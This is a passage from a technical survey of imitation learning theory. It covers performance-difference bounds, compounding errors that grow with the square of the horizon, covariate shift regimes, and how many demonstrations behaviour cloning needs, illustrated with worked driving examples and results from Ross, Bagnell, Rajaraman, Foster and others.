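If someone could observe the costs, they could also use the shared drives in the proof to measure these Q-values. Ross and Bagnell let the learner drive up to a random step, try an action there, and have the expert finish the drive. The total cost from that step on estimates the expert's Q-value in a state that the learner reached. This method needs many drives because each one yields only one estimate, whereas an expert who only names the right action can label every state along the way.

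The expert-state form requires much less. The demonstrations already contain the expert's states and actions, and the learner knows its own action probabilities. For any fixed candidate function Q, Moulin and colleagues estimate the sum from recorded pairs (s_i, a_i) by averaging

Q(s_i, a_i) − Σ_a π(a | s_i) Q(s_i, a)

and this estimate is correct on average. (Their task is also endless and discounted, but the idea carries over.) The difficulty is in choosing Q. The formula calls for the learner's own Q-function, which depends on the unknown reward and on what would happen after actions that the expert never took. It also changes every time the learner's policy changes. A worst case over candidates must therefore cover the Q-function of every policy that the learner might try, and Swamy and colleagues warn that such a class can be far more complex than a class of rewards.

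The expert-state form has another advantage. Moulin and colleagues note that the policy whose states and actions supply the average may depend on the whole history so far. The form therefore still holds for a human driver who remembers a cyclist from a minute ago, even though that driver does not fit the first section's definition of a policy. In the learner-state form, the expert's Q-values would have to depend on the history.

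### A shoulder instead of a ditch

If a shoulder replaces the ditch, a swerve still gives a reward of 0, but the car is on the shoulder at the next step. There, "return" gives a reward of 1 and takes the car back to the road, while "stay" gives a reward of 0 and keeps it on the shoulder. The expert would always return from the shoulder, but it never needs to because it never swerves.

Two learners each swerve with probability 0.1 when on the road. One always returns from the shoulder and the other never does. If the expert drives after either learner swerves or stays on the shoulder for a step, that mistake loses exactly 1 in reward, because the expert returns to the road.

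The learner that returns is on the road with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.91 at steps 1, 2 and 3. The last probability is higher than for the learner that does not return, because a car that swerved at step 1 is back on the road by step 3. The gap is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.91) = 0.281.

The learner that never returns is on the road with probability 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at steps 1, 2 and 3, so its swerves contribute 0.271 to the gap. It is on the shoulder with probability 0.1 at step 2 and 0.19 at step 3, and it makes the wrong choice there each time, which adds 0.29. Its gap is 0.561, the same as with the ditch, because in both cases the learner never gets back to the road.

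The recorded demonstrations cannot distinguish these two learners, because the expert is always on the road, where the two learners have identical action probabilities. Any loss computed from the expert's states is therefore the same for both, however many demonstrations there are.

In the expert-state form, the states and action probabilities are the same for both learners, so the difference between their gaps must come entirely from the unknown Q-values. A swerve lowers the Q-value by 0.91, 0.9 and 1 at the three steps for the learner that returns, and by 2.71, 1.9 and 1 for the one that never returns. In the learner-state form, the expert's Q-values are the same for both, and the difference comes from where the learners go and what they do on the shoulder, which an observer could see by watching them drive.

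Counting the learners' mistakes as they drive still does not determine the value gap, as the table shows. A mistake here is an action that differs from the expert's, and the count excludes actions taken in the ditch, where they have no effect.

| Learner | Per-step error on the expert's states | Expected mistakes on its own states | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.561 |
| Shoulder, always returns | 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
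| Shoulder, never returns | 0.1 | 0.561 | 0.561 |

The learner on the road with the ditch makes slightly fewer mistakes than the one that always returns from the shoulder, but its value gap is twice as large. The gap is the sum of the learner's mistakes at each state, each weighted by how often the learner reaches that state and how much value is lost by making the mistake there. The largest loss from one mistake when the expert drives afterwards, which papers call recoverability, is 3 on the road with the ditch and 1 on the road with the shoulder.

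Ross and Bagnell describe a learner driving near the edge of a cliff, where the expert, once over the edge, would simply go straight. A learner that drives off at once agrees with the expert all the way down, so it scores well as an imitator. A training method that counts every disagreement equally may therefore settle on this policy. Even a crude estimate of how bad it is to go over the edge would help.

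In the learner-state form, "from there" also assumes that the expert takes over. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, a short road to the goal runs between cliffs and a longer one is safe. Only the expert can drive the short road. At the fork, the expert's Q-value is higher for the short road, so taking the safe road counts as a mistake. If the learner takes the short road, the formula assigns no loss to the fork and all the loss from the fall to the later moment when the car leaves the road. The total is still exact, but a learner that minimises these losses one step at a time may choose the short road and crash.

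### When the data come from the wrong states

Kakade and Langford used their lemma to identify a related problem, which they called a measure mismatch. The effect of a small change to a policy depends on the states the policy visits now, but the policy's distance from the optimum depends on the states an optimal policy would visit. In a two-state example, a standard gradient method improved the policy's behaviour in the state it visited more often. This reduced the probability of being in the other state, where learning was most needed, from 0.2 to as low as 10^(−7).

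They control the mismatch with the largest ratio between the two state distributions, and the same device works for imitation with the roles reversed. Suppose that no action is ever better than the expert's, so that every bracket in the learner-state form is zero or positive. Suppose also that, wherever the bracket is positive, the learner is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in that state. Then

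J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ C Σ_h Σ_s d_h^{π_E}(s) [ V_h^{π_E}(s) − Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^{π_E}(s, a) ]

The right-hand side averages over the expert's states but still contains the expert's unknown Q-values. In the example of the road with the ditch, the learner makes all its mistakes on the road, where it is never more likely to be than the expert is. So C = 1, and the bound is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, close to the true gap of 0.561. For the learner that always returns from the shoulder, C is also 1 and the bound is 0.3, while the true gap is 0.281. For the learner that never returns, no finite C exists, because it makes mistakes in a state that the expert never enters.

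This bound fails when the learner reaches states that the expert does not visit and in which the learner's choices still matter. Leaving the expert's states is not enough by itself. The expert visits neither the shoulder nor the ditch, but in the ditch the learner has no decisions left to get wrong.

### The lemma for language models

Recent work applies the lemma to distillation, in which a student language model learns from a teacher model. The text so far is the state, and the next token, a word or a piece of one, is the action. *RISE* (2026) uses the learner-state form, with the average over texts that the student itself has written. The bracket can also be written as

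Σ_a [ π_{E,h}(a | s) − π_h(a | s) ] Q_h^{π_E}(s, a)

If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most the total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher at that point in the text. Adding up the steps gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ H √(L/2)

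where L is the average of these divergences over the student's own texts. Anyone who can run both models can estimate L without seeing a reward. *RISE* adds a separate term for the teacher's own shortfall from the best possible policy, which remains however well the student copies. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) makes the same split in order to choose among several teachers token by token.

Without the Q-values, the bound treats every difference between the models as if it fell on the most and least valuable tokens available. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.0002, the bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, although the gap cannot exceed 1. The average divergence would have to be below 0.000002 for the bound to be less than 1.

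## Why can small errors add up to a loss that grows with the square of time?

Recorded demonstrations show how often a learner disagrees with the expert on the expert's own states, but not what the learner does after leaving them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived how large the value gap can be when that error rate is all anyone knows. If each step pays between 0 and 1 and the per-step error is ε, then

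J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(H, εH²)

One factor of H appears because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can reduce the reward over more remaining steps.

### From an error rate to a gap

Suppose the expert and the learner drive identical cars on identical roads and face the same chance events, so that whenever both cars are in the same state and both drivers take the same action, both cars move to the same next state. Assume for now that neither driver acts at random. The cars stay in the same state until the drivers first disagree, so the first disagreement always happens in a state that the expert reached. An error rate measured on the expert's states is therefore enough for the proof.

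Let ε_h be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the expert's state at step h, so that ε is the average of ε_1, …, ε_H. The probability that the drivers have disagreed at least once by step h is at most

ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_h

because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If the drivers have not disagreed by then, their states and actions are identical. The sum is therefore also an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions of states and actions at step h. With the same error at every step, the limit is hε.

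Whatever the reward is, the gap is at most the sum of these distances over all steps, as the second section showed. With a constant error this gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2

which is about half of εH². The full εH² is needed when the errors are uneven. An error at step 1 adds to the distance at all H steps, while an error at step H adds to only one, so the worst case puts all the errors at the start.

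For the late-turning driver, ε is 0.001, the gap is 6, and εH² is 10. If the bend came at step 1 instead, ε would be the same but the gap would be 9.9.

Syed and Schapire have a shorter proof that considers whole drives. At most a fraction εH of the expert's drives contain any disagreement, and on the rest the learner would have done the same as the expert. The loss on a drive with a disagreement is at most the reward range R, so the gap is at most εH × R, which is how the first section stated the bound.

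For experts who act at random, Syed and Schapire proved a weaker bound of 2√ε × H², which is 63 times as large as εH² when ε = 0.001. Rajaraman and colleagues later showed that εH² still holds if ε is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities on the expert's states. For a learner that always takes the same action in a given state, that distance is the probability that the expert takes a different one, so its average is the ordinary error rate and the square root is unnecessary.

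### When one mistake forfeits the rest

Rajaraman and colleagues also give an informal version of the argument based on the first mistake. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step, and a mistake forfeits the reward for that step and every later one. The first mistake comes at step h with probability ε(1 − ε)^(h−1) and loses H − h + 1, so the gap is

Σ_h ε(1 − ε)^(h−1) (H − h + 1) = H − [ (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)^H ]

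Each term in the square brackets is the probability that the learner has made no mistake by that step. With H = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.561, the same gap as in the previous section's example of the road with the ditch.

The table uses ε = 0.001, so the learner agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time on the expert's states.

| H | Gap if a mistake costs only its own step | Gap if a mistake forfeits the rest | min(H, εH²) |
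|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 |

Lengthening the drive from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the lost reward by about 75, but lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the loss by only about 24. The growth is close to quadratic only while most drives contain no mistake, which requires εH to be well below 1. On longer roads most drives fail early, and the gap approaches its maximum of H.

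Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading H as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. If the car always returned to the road after ten steps, whatever the learner did, each mistake would add at most about 10 to the gap. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the gap would be at most about 10 instead of 368.

### A tight bound that leaves out the data

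Without further assumptions, the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Ross and colleagues support this with two examples. In one, which comes from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper and uses costs instead of rewards, the learner's expected cost is

(1 − εH) J(π_E) + εH²

This is the expected loss of a learner that incurs the maximum loss of H with probability εH and otherwise matches the expert. If the expert's loss is zero, the gap is exactly εH².

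The other example, from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen, concerns a learner that predicts the next item in a sequence. In training it receives the correct previous item as input, but in use it receives its own previous output. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of mistakes in use is

H/2 + 1/2 − [ 1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1) ] / (4ε)

For ε = 0.001, this is about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items and 284 in 1,000. If all the inputs were correct, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

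Both examples assume a learner with error ε, without showing that training would produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning has a gap of exactly zero after a single demonstration. The road with the ditch shows how this can happen. The expert never leaves the road, so one recorded drive contains the correct action for every state the expert visits, and a learner that copies it has ε = 0. The bound limits the value gap for a given error rate, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations needed to reach that rate.

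The bound is also of little use when actions are continuous. A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so ε is 1 and the bound is just H. Replacing the error rate with the average distance between actions does not fix this, because small differences grow exponentially in some control tasks.

### The racing and platform games

Ross and Bagnell tested imitation on Super Tux Kart, the racing game from the first section, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. They compared ordinary supervised learning with methods that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. One of these, forward training, trains a separate policy for each step on the states that earlier policies lead to. Another, SMILe, starts with the expert in control and in each round transfers some of the probability of acting to a newly trained policy.

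Ross and colleagues ran both games again in their follow-up paper. The kart's controller used a linear formula to calculate a steering angle from a 25 by 19 pixel image. The track floated in space, and whenever the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle. Supervised learning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and the learner could not learn from them how to recover. Bagnell reports that this method led to three to four falls per lap and that its error on held-out data was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting.

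The learner trained with SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. SMILe's theoretical guarantee requires on the order of H² log H rounds, which would be millions for a lap of about 1,000 steps, so this result hardly tests the guarantee.

In the platform game, the planning program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The supervised learner often got stuck right against one, because no demonstration had started from that position. Collecting more demonstrations from the program did not help.

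These results are good evidence that a learner can score well on the expert's states and still fail on the states it reaches itself. They are not evidence that the loss grows with the square of the horizon, because the follow-up experiments varied the amount of data, not the length of the task, and because the kart did not lose the rest of the lap when it fell.

In a 2010 blog review, *efficient reductions for imitation*, the reviewer objected that the new methods need an expert available throughout training, and could not imagine a practical case. The reviewer suggested that recording the expert from randomly disturbed starting states might work as well.

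### Mild, fixable and severe covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) ask when a learner can do without such an expert. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the learner's policy class. They distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Is the expert's policy in the learner's class? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Limit on behaviour cloning's gap | Remedy |
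|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Makes no difference | 0 | More demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often | min(CμεH, εH²) | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | min(H, εH²) | Queries to the expert |

The term CμεH follows from the previous section's bound with the ratio C, because a disagreement lowers the value by at most the recoverability μ. With ε = 0.001, H = 1,000, μ = 1 and C = 5, the gap is at most 5, while εH² is 1,000.

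In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues run the learner in a simulator and estimate the ratio of how often it reaches each state to how often the expert does. They then retrain it on the recorded demonstrations, giving more weight to states where this ratio is higher. If no policy in the class can copy the expert everywhere, the retrained learner makes its errors where they add less to the gap. If the estimated ratios are accurate and the weighted training error is ε, the gap is at most μεH, without the factor C.

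This is useful only if C is small enough, and a finite C can still be far too large. Suppose the expert is on the shoulder at some step in one drive out of 10,000 and the learner in one out of 10. Then C is at least 1,000, and with the other numbers unchanged the bound is no better than εH². A collection of 1,000 recorded expert drives would also have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no steps on the shoulder, in which case there would be no shoulder data to reweight.

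In the hard regime, querying the expert helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Spencer and colleagues compare tasks in which recovery takes one step, takes k steps or is impossible. Behaviour cloning can lose on the order of εH² in all three, even where a single correct action would undo the mistake, because the demonstrations never include that action. Querying the expert reduces the loss to the order of kεH when recovery takes k steps, but does not help when recovery is impossible.

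The kart's learner was not in the easy regime, since its error did not disappear with more data. A linear controller could still stay on the track, because one trained on the learner's own states never fell off.

Many standard benchmarks seem to cause much smaller losses. With 25 demonstrations, Spencer and colleagues' behaviour cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walking task, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on a running task, where the expert scored 4,487. Among the simulated robots, a four-legged one had the largest shortfall, scoring 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, though both scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and so are unsuitable for studying compounding errors. The scores alone don't show that the error rate was near zero, since a robot that quickly regains its balance could make frequent errors and still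 have a small gap. In either case, a method designed to prevent compounding has almost nothing to improve on these tasks.

### When past actions become inputs

A learner's actions affect its later inputs by changing how the car moves along the road, and also directly if the policy receives its own previous action as an input. Suppose a driver switches between throttle and brake ten times in 1,000 steps. The rule "repeat the previous action" agrees with the driver at 99 per cent of the steps, so ε is only 0.01. But a car that follows this rule by itself never switches, so if it starts on the throttle, it will drive through every red light.

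Spencer and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a learner approaching a yellow light relies mostly on its previous action. Once it brakes by mistake, that action becomes the next input and leads it to brake again.

In 2019 de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attributed such failures to causal misidentification, meaning that the learner gets the causes of the expert's actions wrong. They saw a telltale sign of this in the learner performing worse when given more information. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so there was no hidden common cause, and that behaviour cloning would have learned the right rule with unlimited data covering every state and a rich enough policy class. They therefore treat the failures as covariate shift, made worse by feedback and by limited data or a limited policy class. They accept that a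 hidden cause would be a different problem that more data would not solve.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that methods for covariate shift change the states on which the training loss is evaluated, but not the relation between what the learner observes and what the expert does. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian whom the learner's camera cannot see, reweighting the recorded states cannot reveal the pedestrian.

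Researchers also have fixes for particular shortcuts. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites one method that hides the car's past positions in half the training examples, and another that penalises the learner for relying on its past actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds no evidence that such fixes transfer from one shortcut to another. In the case it studies, the learner can fit part of its training target exactly by copying an input, so more data does not remove the shortcut.

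An exact shortcut would be harmless if the deployed learner started where the expert did and its inputs arose as they did in the recordings, because ε and therefore the gap would be 0. It does harm when an input that came from the expert's behaviour in the recordings comes from the learner's own behaviour in deployment.

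## How many demonstrations does a small gap require?

The bound εH² gives the gap in terms of the error rate, but someone planning to record an expert chooses the number of demonstrations, n. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that in problems with a finite number S of states, behaviour cloning has an average gap of at most order SH²/n. No method does better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. Foster and colleagues later proved a bound that does not depend on the horizon when the reward range and the set of candidate policies are fixed. Both results are correct, but they differ in how much can be learned about the other steps from a recording of one step.

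### States missing from the data

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. A learner that copies every recorded action can then go wrong only in states that the recordings lack. If the expert is in some state at step h with probability p, all n recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so this state adds at most

p(1 − p)^n

to the average error rate at step h. The product is small for common states, which the recordings almost certainly contain, and for very rare ones, which hardly matter. It peaks near p = 1/n and never exceeds 0.37/n. The icy road in the first section, with ice in one drive out of twenty and twenty recorded drives, lies almost exactly at the peak. With S states the error rate is at most 0.37S/n, and putting this into εH² gives a gap of order SH²/n.

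To show that no method can improve on this, Rajaraman and colleagues built a problem out of states at the peak. In a version with S = 12 and n = 999, eleven states are stretches of road and the twelfth is a ditch. One stretch is ordinary and has probability 0.99, and the other ten are hazards with probability 0.001 each. Each stretch has two possible actions. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new stretch, drawn at random with these probabilities. The other leads to the ditch, which gives no reward and has no way out. The right response to a hazard may differ from step to step, so a recording of the response at step 10 doesn't help at step 11.

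The chance that none of the 999 recordings contains a given hazard at a given step is 0.999^999, or about 0.37. In that case the learner has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time if the problem's designer chose the right responses by tossing coins. Its error rate per step is therefore 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.0018. Even at this rate, the average gap is about 8.8 on a road of 100 steps and about 544 on a road of 1,000.

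Querying the expert does not help when any departure from the expert's action lands the learner in the ditch, where the expert's answers are worthless. The learner then learns most by following the expert to the end of every episode, and n such episodes contain no more information than n recordings. Queries can help where mistakes are easy to undo. Knowing the transition rule lowers the factor H² to H^(3/2) for a deterministic expert.

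### Choosing the policy that makes the recordings most likely

Foster and colleagues start from a set Π of candidate policies and assume that it contains the expert's. Log-loss behaviour cloning picks the policy in Π with the smallest total

Σ_i Σ_h log( 1 / π_h(a_h^i | s_h^i) )

over all recorded drives i and steps h. Next-token prediction for language models is an instance of this method.

The probability of a complete drive under π is the probability of its starting state, times the transition probabilities, times the action probabilities π_h(a_h | s_h). Only the action probabilities depend on π, so minimising the sum above means choosing the policy that makes the whole collection of drives most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. The learner is in effect estimating a distribution over complete drives, even though the loss is a sum over single steps.

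Foster and colleagues measure the error of that estimate by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over drives, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ_o ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²

where o runs over all possible drives. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that log-loss behaviour cloning selects satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

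where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and the logarithm is natural.

To prove this, suppose a candidate π has squared distance D² from the expert, and let P_π(o)/P_E(o) be the ratio of the probabilities that the candidate and the expert give to a recorded drive o. Expanding the square in the definition of D² shows that the square root of this ratio averages 1 − D²/2 over the expert's drives. The drives are independent, so the product of n such square roots averages (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Training can prefer π to the expert's own policy only if this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m, so training prefers π with probability at most e^(−nD²/2). Adding these bounds over all candidates with D² above 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n shows that training prefers any of them to the expert's policy with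 probability at most δ.

The horizon does not enter this proof because each complete drive counts as one observation. A longer drive is still one observation.

### Disagreement over a whole drive

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues then prove that

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R · D²

and conclude that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With R = 1, 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is 8 × log(40,000)/1,000, or about 0.085, whether a drive has 10 steps or 10,000. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises the bound only to 0.14. With 1,000 candidates, lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 8,500 demonstrations. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound is 8.5 for a drive of 100 steps and 85 for a drive of 1,000, which is 8.5 per cent of the largest possible total in both cases.

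The central quantity in the proof is the trajectory-level disagreement, ρ. One policy drives while the other names the action it would have taken in each state, and ρ is the probability that they differ at least once before the end. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is the same whichever of the two is driving. The probability that they agree throughout is

1 − ρ = Σ P(s_1) Π_h π_{E,h}(a_h | s_h) π_h(a_h | s_h) P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h)

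where the sum runs over all drives, and swapping π_E and π leaves the formula unchanged. As in the proof of the εH² bound, it makes no difference who drives until the first disagreement, and by then the drive has already counted.

The per-step error has no such symmetry. The late-turning driver from the first section disagrees with the expert at 0.1 per cent of steps when the expert drives. This could rise to 6.1 per cent when the learner drives, if the expert would act differently at every step in the ditch. ρ is 0.1 in both cases. The three learners on the three-step roads averaged between 0.271 and 0.561 mistakes in their own states, but all three have ρ = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

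The symmetry removes the mismatch described in the previous section, where the data come from the expert's states but the loss comes from the learner's. Two inequalities complete the proof.

The gap is at most R × ρ, by Syed and Schapire's argument about whole drives from the previous section. They then replaced ρ with its upper limit εH, which made the bound depend on the horizon again.

The disagreement ρ is also at most D². Some drives contain an action the expert would not take. A deterministic expert produces these with probability zero, so each adds (√P_π(o) − 0)² = P_π(o) to D². Together they add the probability that the learner, driving by itself, departs from the expert at least once, which is ρ. The gap is therefore at most R·D². Foster and colleagues go through another measure of distance and get a bound four times as large, 4R·D². For the late-turning driver, D² is about 0.103.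 Under dense reward, the true gap is 6, R·D² is 10.3, and 4R·D² is 41.

The squared distance is essential for the rate. The inequality would be trivial to prove with the total variation distance between drives instead, since the reward on any drive lies between 0 and R. But for a general policy class, the maximum-likelihood guarantee bounds total variation only to the order of 1/√n, so guaranteeing a small gap this way would require far more data.

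### What the older argument gave away

The earlier analysis showed that training on n drives leaves a per-step error of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, and that a per-step error of ε leads to a gap of at most R × H × ε. Each bound is tight for some problem, but with a fixed set of policies, no problem makes both tight at once.

Suppose a learner has a per-step error of 1/n. If its mistakes are bunched, so that it is wrong at every step of one drive in n and right on all the others, the n recordings may well contain no such drive, and training can produce this learner. But ρ is then only 1/n, so the factor H is unnecessary. If its mistakes are spread out, at most one to a drive, ρ is H/n. But the n recordings would then contain about H drives on which the learner disagrees with the expert, so training would have rejected it.

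This reasoning applies to any loss. If all the candidates are deterministic and the expert is among them, ordinary behaviour cloning finds a policy that matches every recorded action. A policy with disagreement ρ matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)^n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most R × log(|Π|/δ)/n. In the worked case this bound is 0.0099, far below 0.085. Foster and colleagues also prove this result, up to a constant, so removing the horizon for a deterministic expert does not require the logarithmic loss.

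They add that the logarithmic loss is more robust when training stops short of the best policy. Leftover error of ε_opt can add RHε_opt to the value gap with the mistake count, but only about Rε_opt with the logarithmic loss. However, they measure this error per step for the mistake count and per drive for the logarithmic loss. An excess logarithmic loss of e at every step adds up to eH over a drive, so longer tasks need more accurate training with either loss. The clearer advantage of the logarithmic loss is that it also works for experts who act at random.

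### One rule for all steps, or one for each

Counting policies shows that the two theorems agree up to a factor of log A. In a problem with S states and A actions, there are A^S deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, so log|Π| = S log A. If the policy may use a different rule at each step, there are A^(SH), and log|Π| = SH log A. Putting the larger figure into Foster and colleagues' bound with R = H gives a gap of order SH² log A/n, compared with Rajaraman and colleagues' SH²/n. One factor of H comes from the reward range and the other from the number of separate rules to learn.

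If a hazard on the road calls for the same response at every step, one recording of it at any step is enough. The 999 recordings of a 100-step road contain 99,900 steps, and the chance that a given hazard appears in none of them is below 10^(−43). The average gap therefore falls from 8.8 to practically zero, although the ditch is still there and one mistake still forfeits everything.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), which extends imitation to several agents, gives the same interpretation, that for a deterministic expert the horizon matters only if rewards are dense or the policy class changes from step to step. Foster and colleagues call the favourable case parameter sharing, and it includes policies that depend on the step, as long as the same parameters are used at every step. Nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters in this way. For example, a transformer, the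 usual architecture for language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text.

Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so |Π| must be replaced by the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the class. The approximation must be finer on longer tasks, because small differences in probability multiply over a drive. For a policy with d adjustable weights in a linear formula, the bound on D² is of order d log(Hn)/n when the other constants are fixed, so it now depends on the horizon H, but only logarithmically. For classes that a fixed number of parameters can't describe, the bound can depend on a power of H.

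### A limit that also binds online methods

With dense rewards, the bound still grows in proportion to H, and Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable. Their example has two states, and each episode stays in the state where it starts. In the common state, both candidate experts act the same way and there is no reward. In the rare state, which occurs in roughly one of every 56n episodes, one candidate always takes action a and the other always takes b, and each step gives a reward of 1 for matching the true expert.

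The learner almost certainly won't see the rare state in n episodes, so it can only guess which expert it is imitating. If it guesses wrong, it loses the reward at all H steps whenever the rare state comes up. The average gap is therefore of order H/n.

A wrong action in this example loses only 1 unit of reward, because an expert who took over would earn the full reward from the next step on. The recoverability μ is therefore as favourable as in the easiest tasks of the previous sections. Queries still do not help, because the learner cannot choose its starting state and both experts give the same answers in the common state. Knowing the transition rule does not help either.

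No online method can therefore beat log-loss behaviour cloning on every policy class, but some may beat it on particular classes. For example, when each step has its own rule, a version of DAgger, the standard online method, has a guarantee with μ in place of R.

The comparison also depends on how one measures the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count episodes, so an hour of recorded driving counts the same as an hour of answering a learner's questions. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the individual states that the expert labels. On that measure, a method that asks for one label per round provably beats behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. The appropriate count depends on whether the expert can label an isolated state without driving the rest of the road.

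### Experts who act at random

When the expert acts at random, the bound 4R·D² can fail. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between a road that gives a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps and a road that gives none. A learner that estimates the coin's probability from 100 demonstrations will typically be off by about 0.05. If it chooses the rewarded road with probability 0.45, its gap is 5, but D² is about 0.0025, so 4R·D² is about 1. Both policies produce both kinds of drive, so no single drive reveals the error.

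Foster and colleagues' general bound has an extra term for this. Leaving out constants, it is

J(π_E) − J(π) ≲ √( σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its prospects:

σ² = Σ_h E_{π_E}[ ( V_h^{π_E}(s_h) − Q_h^{π_E}(s_h, a_h) )² ]

At the fork, V is 50 and the two Q-values are 100 and 0, so σ² is 2,500, and √(σ²/n) with n = 100 is 5, as in the example. If the expert instead tosses a coin at each of 100 steps for a reward of 1 or 0, and no toss affects later steps, σ² is 100 × 0.25 = 25 and √(σ²/n) is 0.5. A learner that uses one probability for all steps estimates it from 10,000 tosses, so the estimate is typically off by 0.005, which adds up to a gap of about 0.5 over 100 steps.

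If an expert chooses at random only between equally good actions, σ² = 0 and the rate returns to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This is true of every optimal expert, so the slow rate can arise only when the expert sometimes chooses worse actions than it could have.

Foster and colleagues show that σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, and so at most R². When R = 1, this bound again does not depend on the horizon. When R = H, σ² can be as large as H², as at the fork, and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the gap below a fixed size is then proportional to H², even with shared parameters. If no single action changes the expert's prospects by more than a fixed amount in either direction, σ² and the number of demonstrations grow only in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any σ² between H and H², there is a problem where the gap is at least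 of order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8, with or without queries.

Rajaraman and colleagues found a faster rate for random experts, SH² log(n)/n, which looks like a contradiction. Their learner plays each action in the proportion in which it appears in the recordings. Averaged over collections of recordings, it earns the same as a learner that copies the first recording to pass through each state. They compare this copying learner with an imaginary one that copies in the same way but draws a fresh action from the expert's policy in unrecorded states. All of the imaginary learner's actions are therefore draws from the expert's policy, so on average it earns exactly what the expert earns. The two learners differ only on drives that reach an unrecorded state. Such drives have a probability of order SH log(n)/n, and the difference in earnings on each is at most H.

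Rajaraman and colleagues bound the average gap over collections of data. At the fork, a learner that copies the observed frequency is equally likely to have a gap of −5 or 5, so its average gap is zero, although no single collection gives a gap of zero. Foster and colleagues show that the fast rate cannot hold for the gap from a single collection, even with constant probability, and they regard that rate as a peculiarity of small finite problems.

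The table gives the number of demonstrations these upper bounds require for a gap of g, omitting constants and minor logarithms. Π_1 is the set of possible rules at a single step.

| Expert | Policy | Only the outcome pays (R = 1) | Every step pays (R = H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | log\|Π\| / g | H log\|Π\| / g |
| Deterministic | Separate rule for each step | H log\|Π_1\| / g | H² log\|Π_1\| / g |
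| Random, worst case | Shared across steps | log\|Π\| / g² | H² log\|Π\| / g² |
| Random, each action of limited effect | Shared across steps | log\|Π\| / g² | H log\|Π\| / g² |

Adversarial methods match rewards instead of actions, which changes how many demonstrations they need. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* points out that behaviour cloning estimates the expert's policy, whereas an adversarial method estimates the expert's average reward under each candidate reward. The number of demonstrations it needs therefore depends on the number of candidate rewards, and in a random environment it is proportional to 1/g² even for a deterministic expert. For g = 0.01, that factor is 10,000, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning, so the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations only if the rewards are far simpler to describe than the policies.

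### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

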